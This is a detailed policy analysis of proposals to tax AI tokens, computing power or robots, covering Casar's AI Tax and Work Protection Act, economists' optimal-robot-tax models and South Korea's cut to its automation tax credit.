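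Gates's other argument to Klein, that cost savings shouldn't dictate the pace of automation, would apply even under a perfectly neutral tax system, so it would hold even if Watson and Hemel were right about everything. But equal tax treatment wouldn't save the worker in Gates's example from the $10-an-hour robot, and a tax heavy enough to do so would have to favour people deliberately. Gates would need to defend that tax by appealing to the value of work, and concede to the critics that it doesn't correct a flaw in the tax code.

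Etzioni stays closer to neutrality. In his August column for GeekWire, he asks Congress to "equalize the tax treatment of labor and capital", and thinks it could do so in its next session. His reasoning is the same as Gates's, with the same weakness on write-offs. Congress could equalise treatment by taxing machines more or work less, but only taxing machines more would raise the money he wants to spend on workers.

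## Can a tax on AI tokens be defined and collected?

The payroll tax on robot work that Gates suggested to Ezra Klein needs a measure of how much work a machine does. Tokens are the obvious measure for software, because AI companies already count them. Rzeczpospolita objects that a token is too hard to define. This is a strong objection to a fixed charge per token, but a weak one to a tax on the value of the tokens sold. Collecting the tax is harder than defining it. A government could probably collect a small percentage, but a tax big enough to replace the payroll tax on lost jobs would give employers good reason to run their AI where the tax doesn't apply.

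### What counts as one token?

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, asked how anyone could identify one token when a computer can divide and rearrange data in endless ways. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he said in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). His objection is closer to the argument in Rzeczpospolita than Etzioni's column is. He was discussing token and robot taxes in general, in May, three months before Gates's essay.

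An AI company can identify its own tokens well enough to bill for them, but one company's token isn't the same as another's. Each model has a tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens, and one might cut a sentence into 20 tokens where another makes 30. A fixed charge per token would then tax the second model 50% more for the same sentence. Token counts can vary even more between languages. *Token-as-a-Utility* (Aun, Liew and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the same content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

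A company could also lower its tax by redesigning the tokeniser so that each token covered more text. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for token taxes but accept that tokens are "not a standard unit of measurement". They don't mind companies using fewer tokens, because they expect this to save energy. They would set separate rates for families of models to deal with the differences between languages. Officials would then have to revise the rates as companies released new models.

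Token counts are a poor guide to computing work too. When a chip answers several users at once, it reads the model's stored parameters once for all of them, so each user's share of that work shrinks as more people join. Suppose the reading takes 32 units of work per step and each user's own text adds one. A token then takes 33 units for a user alone on the machine, but only two for each of 32 users sharing it. Aun and colleagues prove that no meter can simultaneously add up across requests, ignore the machine's other users and match the cost exactly. In their simulations, a flat charge per token mispriced customers by a factor of 7.36. A unit that allowed for differences between models and requests cut this to 2.39, and also correcting for how busy the machine was cut it to 1.06.

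This is a serious problem for companies that share the cost of a data centre, but less so for a tax authority. A tax on beer doesn't have to match the cost of brewing it. The government needs a number that the taxpayer can't easily change, and the amount on an invoice is better for that than a token count. A percentage tax on a $10,000 bill is the same whether the bill covers three billion tokens or five billion. Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage of this kind, so they would need their separate rates mainly to correct for language.

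### A calculus class and a call centre

Etzioni's main complaint would apply even if every token were identical. "Taxing tokens is like taxing keystrokes", he writes in his GeekWire column, because tokens measure effort and not lost jobs. In his example, a high school class working through calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a model that replaces a 40-person call centre might use relatively few. He concludes that the tax would fall hardest on the uses Gates wants to protect.

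Suppose the forty workers earn $45,000 each, so their employer pays $137,700 a year in payroll tax on their wages. Suppose also that the AI that replaces them uses five billion tokens a year, or about 6,250 per call if each worker used to take ten calls an hour. At $2 per million, the tokens would cost $10,000 a year. To recover the lost payroll tax, the government would have to charge $27.54 per million tokens, about 14 times their price.

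The same charge would apply to a student who used ten million tokens in a year. The tokens would cost $20 and the tax about $275. A class of 30 such students would owe roughly $8,260, although nobody had lost a job to their use of AI. In this example the tax doesn't fall hardest on any one class, as Etzioni suggests, but a large school with 17 such classes would owe more than the call centre that had dismissed forty people.

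The result depends heavily on how many tokens the call centre uses. If the AI reread a long manual before every answer and used 50 billion tokens, a tax of $2.75 per million would raise the same sum, and the student would owe about $28. No single rate can therefore substitute for payroll tax across different kinds of work. A call centre could also reduce its tax by switching to a model that uses fewer tokens, without rehiring anyone.

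The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, makes a similar objection to taxes on computing power in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*. It argues that AI sometimes replaces workers and sometimes helps them, and that its effect on workers will keep changing as people find new uses for it. A call-centre worker who drafts replies with AI may use as many tokens as a system that answers customers on its own.

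Exempting schools would help the calculus class, since a seller can check whether a customer is a school. It is much harder to separate good uses from bad ones within a company. Many economists would exempt business purchases altogether. Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, by Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, recommends taxing tokens only when the final user buys them, because a tax on business purchases adds to costs at each stage of production. Irwin and colleagues agree. Under their version, the student with a private account would pay, but the call centre would not, because its tokens are a business expense. That may be a sensible way to raise money, but it would not serve Gates's aim of discouraging employers from replacing people.

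### What happens as prices fall

Etzioni cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of matching the performance of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, fell about 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to seven cents by October 2024. These prices are for a fixed level of performance, so an employer who always bought the newest model would have saved less.

A fixed tax per token becomes a larger share of the price as the price falls. Mark Cuban, the investor and television personality, has suggested a federal tax of under 50 cents per million tokens, according to CryptoNewz's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. A 50-cent tax would add 25% to a price of $2 but about 700% to a price of seven cents. Bloomberg Government reported in May that Tom Steyer, then running for governor of California, wanted a tax of "a fraction of a cent" on every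 unit of data, without saying what fraction. Even a thousandth of a cent per token would be $10 per million tokens, five times the $2 price in the call-centre example.

A percentage tax has the opposite weakness, because it raises less as token prices fall. If the price in the example fell from $2 to 20 cents per million, the call centre's bill would drop from $10,000 to $1,000, and a 10% tax would raise $100 instead of $1,000, even though the forty workers would still be out of a job. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, describes the choice as between a fixed tax that becomes confiscatory and an adjusted one whose revenue collapses.

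"Collapses" is probably too strong for the country as a whole, because people use more tokens as prices fall. Aun and colleagues report official Chinese figures showing that daily token use rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion by March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase. If prices had fallen 280-fold over the same period, total spending would still have risen fivefold. The two figures come from different countries and years, so the calculation only gives a sense of scale. But it weakens Etzioni's warning that a token tax would tie the safety net to a number that falls every year, because revenue also depends on how many tokens people buy.

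### Private machines and foreign suppliers

Etzioni also argues that "you can't collect it." Models now run on laptops and phones, and on servers in countries that wouldn't adopt the tax. He thinks a token tax would in practice apply only to customers who use an American company's model over the internet.

Irwin and colleagues think governments could make cloud companies, which rent out the computers that many models run on, collect most of the tax. The cloud company would first check the AI company's reported token count by examining what goes into the model and what comes out. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use. As a last resort, it would inspect the model's inner workings. The scheme is weaker where one company both owns the cloud and sells the model, because it would be checking itself. Irwin and colleagues say only that the same duties should apply to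 the combined business.

Invoices would also help the government collect the tax. An employer deducts its token bill from taxable profit, so the tax authority can already ask to see the bill and compare it with the sales the AI company reports. This works even for a foreign supplier if the law makes the American customer responsible for the tax. An employer that hid the purchase would have to give up the deduction.

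A company that runs the model itself gets no invoice for tokens. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, without paying for tokens. Irwin and colleagues list such self-hosted models among the problems researchers still have to solve. A small model on the company's own servers could plausibly handle the call centre's five billion tokens a year, which average about 160 a second.

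Whether the employer moves to its own servers depends on the tax rate. With a 3% tax on a $10,000 bill, moving would save $300 a year, which wouldn't pay for the technician. With the $27.54 charge, it would save $137,700. Etzioni's objection is therefore much stronger against a tax meant to change employers' minds than against one meant to raise some money, because the government loses very little revenue when a laptop escapes a small tax.

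### Greg Casar's bill

The most developed proposal for a token tax in the United States came out shortly before Gates's essay. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on August 6, 2026, after outlining an earlier version in May. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026) proposed counting both tokens and the computing power behind them, and charging big corporations a higher rate than individuals for using AI.

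The August bill bases the tax on money instead of computing power. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, the tax would apply to certain companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models. Each company would pay the larger of two amounts each year: 2% of the fair market value of the tokens its models process, or 3% of what it earns from AI services, together with certain dealings with related companies.

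Under Casar's token tax, a company that sold $1 billion of tokens at the market price and had no other AI income would owe $30 million, the larger of 2% of the tokens' value ($20 million) and 3% of its AI income ($30 million). The token calculation gives the larger figure only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's AI income, for instance because it gives many of them away in a free chatbot. For most sales at ordinary prices, the tax is in effect a 3% tax on revenue.

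Casar told The New York Times, in the interview excerpted on TaxProf Blog, that taxing the higher of the two amounts would prevent companies from "gaming the system" by changing the definition of a token. That is a good answer to Holtz-Eakin, because even the token calculation uses value, so a company would gain little by cutting its text into fewer pieces. Officials would still have to estimate what free tokens are worth, which is harder when few companies sell a similar model.

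Under Rep. Greg Casar's bill, a company that uses an open-weight model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). This would cover a call centre that moves to its own servers, but officials would have to decide why the company's wage bill fell. An employer that stopped replacing people who left could say that business was slow. A tax on sales avoids the need to measure displacement, but this rule would require it for the companies that are hardest to monitor.

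Casar responds to the complaint that tokens don't track lost jobs mainly by linking the tax rate to unemployment. The 2% and 3% rates apply while unemployment, on a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work, is 5% or lower, and they increase as unemployment rises above that. This links the tax to job losses in the whole economy but not to the employers responsible. A banking crisis that put people out of work would therefore raise the tax on AI. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax only in an extraordinary national emergency.

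Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says in the office's announcement that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs. That would be true only if AI sales also stayed low. If businesses bought a lot of AI to help their staff, the government would still collect 3% of what they spent with the companies the bill covers.

Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, named in imitation of the agency that created public jobs in the 1930s. It would give grants to states, local governments, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including childcare, health, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time, meaning at least 30 hours a week, and include health insurance and at least 12 weeks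 of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the fund could go to training each year. Casar says that relying on retraining alone during mass unemployment would be like "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic," while Gates wants to spend more on retraining.

Every $100 billion of taxable AI sales would bring in $3 billion at the starting rate, enough for 50,000 jobs if each cost $60,000 a year. The tax would do far less to save existing jobs. In the call-centre example, it adds $300 to the cost of the AI, while the employer saves $137,700 in payroll tax alone. That is a small step towards the goal Casar described in May, when he wrote that the tax would begin to level the playing field between workers and machines. The student's tokens would cost an extra 60 cents. The low rate avoids most of the harm that Etzioni predicts, but it also gives up nearly all of the incentive to keep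 people that Gates wants. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, who also expect a special tax on AI to do "far less than its supporters hope".

The bill has not become law. The House sent it to the Education and Workforce Committee and the Ways and Means Committee, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). PRIA lists no votes on the bill and three co-sponsors, Valerie Foushee, Sara Jacobs and Ro Khanna, all Democrats like Casar. Unless the bill passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and somebody will have to introduce it again. A new version would also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

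### What could a government tax instead?

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many alternatives to a token tax, including taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and employers, as well as general tax reforms. The main alternatives avoid different objections to the token tax.

| Tax | Tokens differ between models | Use doesn't track lost jobs | Prices fall | AI runs privately or abroad |
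|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge per token | Applies | Applies | Tax becomes heavier | Applies |
| Percentage of token sales | Mostly escapes | Applies | Revenue falls unless use grows | Applies |
| Computing power | Escapes, but needs its own unit | Applies | Depends on whether the charge is fixed | Applies to small or foreign machines |
| AI company revenue | Escapes | Applies | Revenue falls unless use grows | Applies |
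| Robots | Escapes, but "robot" needs a definition | Partly escapes | Depends on whether the charge is fixed | Mostly escapes for factory machines |

A tax on computing power would also cover the training of new models, which *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a token tax misses. The paper suggests charging a percentage of what companies pay for time in a data centre, so that the tax reflects the value of the computing. But training a model doesn't replace a worker until somebody uses the model, so covering it matters more for raising money than for protecting jobs. Irwin and colleagues judge that a tax on computing operations would be as easy to audit as a token tax but riskier for innovation.

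Electricity is the easiest thing to measure, because data centres already have meters and a kilowatt-hour is the same everywhere. Leddy reports that Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with a capacity above one megawatt, to raise $1.76 billion a year. Aun and colleagues measured about 0.24 joules of chip energy for each token that a small model produced. At that rate, the call centre's five billion tokens would need about 336 kilowatt-hours, and the tax would be $3.36 a year. Even if the model used a hundred times as much energy, the tax would be $336, too little to affect an employer's decision to automate. Salinas's tax doesn't need to influence hiring, because she wants the money for purposes such as affordable housing and public lands.

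Taxing AI companies' revenue is simpler than taxing tokens and gives almost the same result at ordinary prices. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested a tax of 3% of the revenue from using AI models, even though it would go against his own financial interest (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Mark Kelly's September bill would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies to pay for worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell, 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). But under a revenue tax, companies with many products would have to decide how much of their income comes from AI. If a word processor costs $20 a month and includes an AI assistant, the seller could lower its tax by attributing most of the $20 to the word processor.

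Etzioni prefers a robot tax, which is easier to collect on a factory floor because a welding machine can't be moved to a foreign server. But when Holtz-Eakin asked about tokens, he also asked what counts as one robot. Irwin and colleagues rate two forms of robot tax low on auditability: a levy on automation that leads to layoffs and a rule denying tax deductions for it. A tax on physical machines would also miss the call centre in Etzioni's own example, which replaced forty people without buying a robot. Etzioni also makes a broader request, that Congress tax labour and capital equally. This could avoid the definition problem if Congress changed payroll tax or the write-off rules for all equipment.

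Many free-market critics would rather use existing taxes. "You still have income, you still have consumption. You can tax them," Holtz-Eakin told Bloomberg Government. Casar replies that company profits may have nothing to do with AI, and that a tax on AI works even if employers dismiss people before AI companies make any money. Ramzanali supports the second point, noting in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were unprofitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax.

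But the call centre's owner may be very profitable. Replacing forty workers with $10,000 of tokens would raise its profit by about $1.93 million. A 21% tax on that would be roughly $405,000, nearly three times the employer's payroll tax on the lost jobs. If competition passes most of that gain on to customers, a consumption tax would still apply when they spent it. Instead of a special tax on AI, Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation would extend value-added taxes, a form of consumption tax, to more digital services. About 170 countries have such a tax, but the United States would have to create one first.

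## Would an AI tax slow innovation and make people poorer?

Some critics argue that even an AI tax that a government could define and collect might cost more than it is worth. They reason that AI raises the amount each person can produce, that a tax makes businesses use less AI, that the lost output is worth more than the jobs the tax preserves, and that governments have better ways to share the gains. Gates agrees with much of this. He expects a great deal of innovation, and he wants the tax to slow the shift away from human labour only "a little". He disagrees with the critics about how much that slowdown would cost and what a job is worth.

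Bloomberg's editorial board focused mainly on lost output in its April editorial, arguing that slowing AI makes no more sense than delaying electrification would have made in the 1880s. "Poorer" here means poorer than people would otherwise have been, and the difference can be large. Suppose AI would raise the yearly output of a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one, by another $300 billion each year for ten years. Delaying each increase by a year would cost a total of $3 trillion before the economy caught up.

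A light tax, however, would delay only the uses of AI that are barely profitable. An employer who can halve the cost of a job by automating it would go ahead despite a 5% tax. Bloomberg's comparison fits a ban or a very heavy tax better than a light one.

Pringle quotes Huang as saying in August that when companies become more productive, "they don't lay off people, they hire more people", because they have ambitions to grow. Huang accepts that AI will disrupt many jobs, but if he is right that more productive companies hire more people, a tax on AI would preserve no jobs overall and might prevent some hiring. Pringle also quotes a milder version of the argument from Seamans, who wrote in 2017 that where robots help workers, taxing the robots would reduce hiring and slow wage growth.

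The economist James Bessen offered historical support for this view in a 2017 Fortune column responding to Gates's robot tax proposal. Between 1810 and 1910, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth, yet the number of textile workers grew. Cloth became so cheap that each person bought ten times as much. But making ten times as much cloth with a fiftieth of the labour per yard still takes only a fifth as much labour per person. Population growth must have made up much of the difference, since the United States had about thirteen times as many people by 1910. An industry that automated as thoroughly within ten years would have almost no population growth to offset the lost labour.

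### Summers's 2017 article

Summers made the fullest case against Gates's original robot tax. Rzeczpospolita attributes the words "głęboko wadliwe" ("deeply flawed") to him, but they don't appear in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (Summers, 2017). They are probably a paraphrase of that article, published on March 5, 2017, which calls Gates "profoundly misguided in his proposed solution". The article also contains the phrase "seriously astray", which Pringle quotes.

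Summers first asks why anyone would single out robots. Kiosks that print boarding passes, word processors and mobile banking also save labour, and vaccines destroy jobs in medicine by preventing disease. He also doubts that experts could separate labour-saving activities from labour-enhancing ones, or that the US tax authority could apply the distinction if they did. Gates's newer proposal, a tax on tokens, partly addresses the first objection because it covers software as well as robots. But it makes it harder to separate labour-saving uses from labour-enhancing ones, because the same AI model has far more uses than a welding robot.

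Summers also points out that much automation improves the product. He expected self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers, and robots were already helping surgeons perform some operations better. Competitors copy good ideas, so an innovator keeps only a small part of the benefit. He concludes that the case for subsidising such machines is as strong as the case for taxing them.

His main argument is that a robot tax would reduce total output. He gives the example of 50 people who can produce robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop anyone from making the robots, he writes, when society could instead enjoy the extra output and use taxes and transfers to protect the displaced workers. Reason Foundation's *Robot Tax = Protectionism Against Progress* quoted this passage with approval, so free-market writers were using a former Democratic Treasury Secretary's argument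 long before the current dispute.

The example depends on what happens to the other 50 people. If they find equally productive work, output rises by half, leaving plenty to share. If they find nothing, the robots produce what the 100 workers used to, and there is no extra output to fund the transfers. Society gains only free time, which the 50 may not want. Summers's argument is therefore weakest in the future Gates predicts, where machines can also do most of the jobs that displaced workers might move to.

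It also matters whether governments would share the gains, because a worker who loses a job gets nothing from compensation that Congress could pay but doesn't. Summers compares the robot tax to protectionism, since economists have long argued that a country can compensate the losers from free trade and still come out ahead. But the losses from trade can be serious. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) cites research on how rising imports from China destroyed opportunities for some American workers while creating them for others.

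Instead of a robot tax, Summers suggested major education and retraining reforms, wage subsidies for the groups struggling most, infrastructure investment and possibly direct public employment. Bloomberg's editors would change unemployment insurance so that employers are less afraid to hire people they may not keep, and increase tax breaks for retraining. Both sets of proposals need funding, and critics who reject the AI tax have to say which other tax would provide it.

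### Why economists avoid taxing machines

The theoretical case against taxing machines rests on production efficiency, meaning that an economy cannot make more of one good without making less of another. In 1971 the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under certain assumptions, the best tax system keeps production efficient, even if the government has to use taxes that distort other choices, such as how much people work or what they buy.

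The reasoning is roughly that if a tax pushes companies into wasteful methods, the economy could produce more with the same people and materials. The government could remove the waste, adjust its taxes on what people earn and buy, and leave everybody better off. The best tax system therefore can't include a tax that causes waste in production. Taxes on intermediate goods, the things businesses buy to make other things, cause this waste, and robots and most business tokens are intermediate goods.

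Suppose a robot costs $30,000 a year and does the same job as a worker paid $32,000. A 10% tax raises the robot's cost to $33,000, so the company keeps the worker. The government collects nothing from the tax, and the company spends $2,000 more than it would have without it. That $2,000 could have gone to the worker, the company or its customers.

The calculation assumes that the worker could earn about $32,000 somewhere else. If the alternative is unwanted unemployment, keeping the worker costs society much less than $32,000, and the robot may be the wasteful choice. Diamond and Mirrlees's result applies to competitive markets in which wages adjust until everyone who wants to work at the going rate can do so. Gates could accept the theorem and reply that AI will make this assumption false, but he would need evidence for that.

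Even where the assumptions hold, a small tax does little harm, because it deters only purchases that were barely worthwhile. Suppose companies buy 1,000 machines a year at $100,000 each, and each 1% added to the price cuts sales by 10 machines. A 5% tax prevents 50 purchases. Those buyers would have gained $2,500 each on average, so the loss is $125,000, while the government raises $4.75 million. A 50% tax prevents 500 purchases, from which buyers would have gained $25,000 each on average. Making the tax ten times as high therefore makes the loss a hundred times as large, or $12.5 million.

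This supports Gates's belief that a richer society can "afford a little inefficiency", but it leaves out Summers's point about copying. If each machine also brought $20,000 of benefits to customers and rivals, the 5% tax would cost another $1 million, eight times the loss to the buyers. For a light tax, benefits to outsiders could easily outweigh everything in the standard calculation. These benefits probably vary a lot, since a new way of designing medicines is worth copying and another chatbot for parking fines may not be.

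### When a small robot tax makes sense

Diamond and Mirrlees assumed that the government could set a separate tax rate for every kind of labour. No government can, because it sees that two people each earn $1,000 a week but not that one of them could have earned four times as much. Three teams of economists have studied what this limit means for taxing robots, and each concluded that some departure from production efficiency can help.

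*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) uses a model with two kinds of work. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. People choose a kind of work before starting their careers and can't change later. The government taxes everyone on the same income scale and wants to help routine workers, whose wages fall as robots get cheaper.

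Generous support for low earners also gives high earners a reason to work less. A clerk on $25 an hour earns $1,000 in a 40-hour week, and an engineer on $100 an hour earns the same in 10 hours. If the government gives a large top-up to anyone earning $1,000, the engineer may prefer to work only 10 hours and claim it. If a robot tax raises the clerk's wage to $26 and lowers the engineer's to $98, the engineer has to work 10.6 hours to match the clerk's income. That makes claiming the top-up slightly less attractive, so the government can afford to make it slightly larger, but companies use fewer robots than would be efficient.

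Rebelo and colleagues used US data to calculate the best robot tax for each decade. They also tried a version in which robot prices fall as fast as computer prices did between 1995 and 2015, and another in which the policy starts in 1988.

| Scenario | First decade | Second decade | Third decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot costs fall slowly, tax starts in 2018 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| Robot costs fall as fast as computer prices | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0% |
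| Robot costs fall slowly, tax starts in 1988 | 9.1% | 2.9% | 0.7% |

The tax falls over time because it is meant to help people who chose their occupation before robots became cheap. Younger workers can still choose non-routine work, and keeping wages up for routine work gives them less reason to. Once the older workers have retired, the best rate is zero. Gates's idea of temporarily reserving some jobs has a similar justification, since he worries more about the 55-year-old construction worker than about the next generation of builders.

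Adding the robot tax to a good income tax is worth only 0.21% of consumption to society as a whole. Older routine workers gain as much as 2.2%, and the non-routine workers of the time lose about as much. Rebelo and colleagues also warn that a government would find it hard to end the tax for good. Each new generation of routine workers eventually becomes too old to retrain, so a future government would always be tempted to bring it back.

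Costinot and Werning study how robots change wages at each level of income, without assuming which tasks robots do. They do assume competitive markets and a single income tax scale. In an April 2022 manuscript, they used research on industrial robots in the United States to put the best tax at between 3.78% and 6.42%. The published version has a lower range, 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022) in *Should we tax robots?*. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off."

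Costinot and Werning also expect that the best tax rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises, because each additional robot affects wages less once a country already has many. In a 2018 version of the paper, they added that technological progress is always welcome, even when governments have only limited ways to share its gains. Their model therefore gives some support to a small tax, but it doesn't support the idea that a country would be better off without robots.

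Uwe Thuemmel, an economist whose model includes several occupations and differences in pay within each, is the least enthusiastic. Thuemmel (2018) found a small positive tax for the United States that became negligible as robots got cheaper. The published version, *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (Thuemmel, 2023), instead recommends subsidising robots while they are expensive and taxing them as the price falls, so the direction of the policy depends on the details of the model. The benefits are small in both versions, and in the later one, treating robots differently from other equipment adds almost nothing. A 2019 Tinbergen Institute notice about his dissertation, *Taxing robots?*, sums up his advice as "Not recommended".

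Gates sets no rate in his essay, so a tax that slows automation only "a little" might be as low as these rates. But a tax that low wouldn't save the worker's job in his own example. At 5.1%, it would add 51 cents an hour to the cost of the $10-an-hour robot, and it would have to add about $11.50 to remove the employer's saving.

The models also leave out Gates's main answer to economists, which is that work has a "broader value". They assume that people work only for money and that nobody is unemployed against their will. People's enjoyment of their jobs isn't enough to justify government action, because they already take it into account when they decide which wages to accept. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) cites earlier research which found that tying benefits to work makes sense only if work does good that people overlook when making their own choices.

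Gates does offer an example of such a benefit. An abridged version of his essay, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, mentions research suggesting that factory closures contributed to opioid overdose deaths in parts of the United States. A worker deciding whether to accept a lower wage probably doesn't consider what the plant's closure would do to the neighbours. That harm is a good reason to support employment, but it doesn't show that a robot tax is the best way to do so. Marginal Revolution's *Should we tax robots* (2017) asks why governments wouldn't subsidise wages instead, since an employer might avoid the tax by using more natural resources without hiring anyone.

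### Newer work on taxing AI

The robot models may be out of date in assuming that machines replace lower-paid workers and help higher-paid ones, since Gates expects AI to replace software engineers and paralegals. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) uses the same kind of model, but one in which AI does non-routine cognitive work. In this model, taxing AI becomes optimal when cognitive workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon, according to the paper. Until then, the same reasoning gives no grounds for a special tax on AI, even if AI is already lowering some office workers' pay.

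*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes another argument, by Falk and Tsoukalas, that companies automate too much because each ignores how its layoffs reduce other companies' sales. When a call centre dismisses forty people, they spend less at restaurants and car dealers, but the call centre loses hardly any business. If every employer does the same, they all lose customers. A tax on automation would make each employer pay for some of that damage.

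This argument assumes that nobody else spends the money the employer saves. An opinion piece in The Korea Times (2025) gives the usual reply that the savings return as higher wages, higher profits and lower prices, and create new demand. Whether they return quickly enough depends on who gets them. Customers who pay lower prices will probably spend the difference soon, while wealthy shareholders may save most of their gains. Even then, a government could support spending by cutting other taxes or sending people money, so Falk and Tsoukalas's argument is strongest if the government is slow to do either.

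Korinek and Lockwood look further ahead and argue that the best tax depends on the stage AI has reached. In the first stage, machines do most of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. Taxes on wages then raise very little, and taxes on consumption should replace them. Taxes on computing power or robots would still discourage useful investment. In the second stage, AI systems own or use a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption, so a consumption tax doesn't reach those resources either. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing the machines directly only in this second stage.

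They compare the second stage to harvesting. Taking more from the AI systems' capital each year gives people more now but leaves less to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at about 4%. A 4% tax on $10 trillion of such capital would raise $400 billion a year. The economy Gates wants to tax is still well short of this stage.

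For now, Korinek and Lockwood suggest measures such as a public investment fund that buys shares in AI companies. This would share the gains without making AI more expensive to use, although free-market critics dislike public ownership too. Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave aside taxes meant to steer companies' behaviour. Their work therefore counts against an AI tax as a way of raising money, but is much less relevant to a tax meant to slow automation.

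### What happened in South Korea

South Korea never introduced a robot tax, but it provides the nearest thing to a real test of one. In 2017 its new government announced a cut in a tax credit for automation equipment. The cut took effect in 2018, and the press called it the first robot tax. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues studied the results in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, and the first chapter of the dissertation *Essays on the real effects of Taxation* (2026) gives a fuller account.

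The credit let companies subtract part of the price of a robot from their tax bill, on top of the normal deductions. It fell from 5% to 3% for medium-sized companies and from 3% to 1% for large ones, and stayed at 7% for small ones. A medium-sized company buying a $100,000 robot paid $2,000 more in tax than before, but still received a $3,000 subsidy.

Korean industries then installed about 30% fewer robots a year relative to the same industries in Japan. Affected companies also reduced their investment by about 3% of their total assets compared with similar small companies that kept the full credit. These results strongly support the critics' claim that businesses buy fewer machines when taxes make them more expensive.

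The fall is suspiciously large, though, because a 2% increase in cost doesn't normally make buyers cut their purchases by almost a third. The same government raised the top rate of income tax and cut research credits for large companies. Holtmann and colleagues suggest that the reform also changed what companies expected from future policy, so some of the fall may have been a reaction to the government's general direction. The comparison with Japan also depends on the statistical method, because a simpler calculation gives a fall that the researchers can't confidently distinguish from chance.

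The effect on jobs was weaker, with no measurable change in employment across the affected companies as a whole. Companies with easy access to money hired more people, which suggests that they had been using robots in place of workers and counts against Huang's claim. Companies short of money simply invested less. A separate study of the same reform by Kang and colleagues found that employment rose by about 3.8% at companies with yearly revenue of 50 to 200 billion won (very roughly $40 million to $150 million), while earnings per worker fell. Gates could cite the extra jobs as support, and his critics could cite the lower pay.

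The reform did not clearly make the country poorer either. At the companies with easy access to money, sales and profits improved after they cut back on automation, which Holtmann and colleagues take as a sign that the old credit had encouraged them to buy too many robots. ITIF (2026) cites the study as a warning that taxing robots could stifle innovation, but this finding is evidence against that. ITIF also misreports the reform as a cut from 7% to 3% for large companies.

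South Korea reduced a subsidy, so its experience can't show what happens when a government starts taxing machines it had treated neutrally. Cutting an excessive subsidy can make investment more efficient, while a new tax of the same size might make it less efficient. The company-level figures also exclude firms with very high profits, so they provide little evidence about the giant manufacturers that can afford the most robots.

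### Can a tax spare the beneficial uses?

Gates has consistently said that the tax is partly intended to slow automation. ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019) quotes him saying in 2017 that people should be willing to "slow down the speed of that adoption somewhat". That a tax would slow adoption is therefore not an objection in itself. Critics need to show that it would slow the wrong things, which Gates's promise to spare "purely beneficial" uses is meant to prevent.

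Bloomberg's editors think such a distinction works only in theory. Most jobs are bundles of tasks, they argue, and automating one task gives a worker more time for the others. The same purchase can therefore both replace labour and make it more productive. They add that nobody can yet predict which skills AI will make more valuable, just as no Victorian official could have known how to tax investment in electricity in a way that improved the job market.

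Suppose a clinic has four doctors who each work 40 hours a week and spend 10 of them writing notes, which leaves 120 hours in total for patients. If AI takes over the notes, the clinic can offer 160 hours with the same four doctors, or keep offering 120 and dismiss one. The software, the token bill and the number of notes per patient are the same in both cases. Whether the clinic dismisses a doctor depends on whether more patients come, which the tax office can't know when the clinic buys the software.

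Gates's own examples have this problem, because AI makes medicine and education cheaper partly by reducing the paid work each patient or pupil needs. A use of AI can help millions of people and still eliminate somebody's job, so "purely beneficial" can't mean that no worker loses out.

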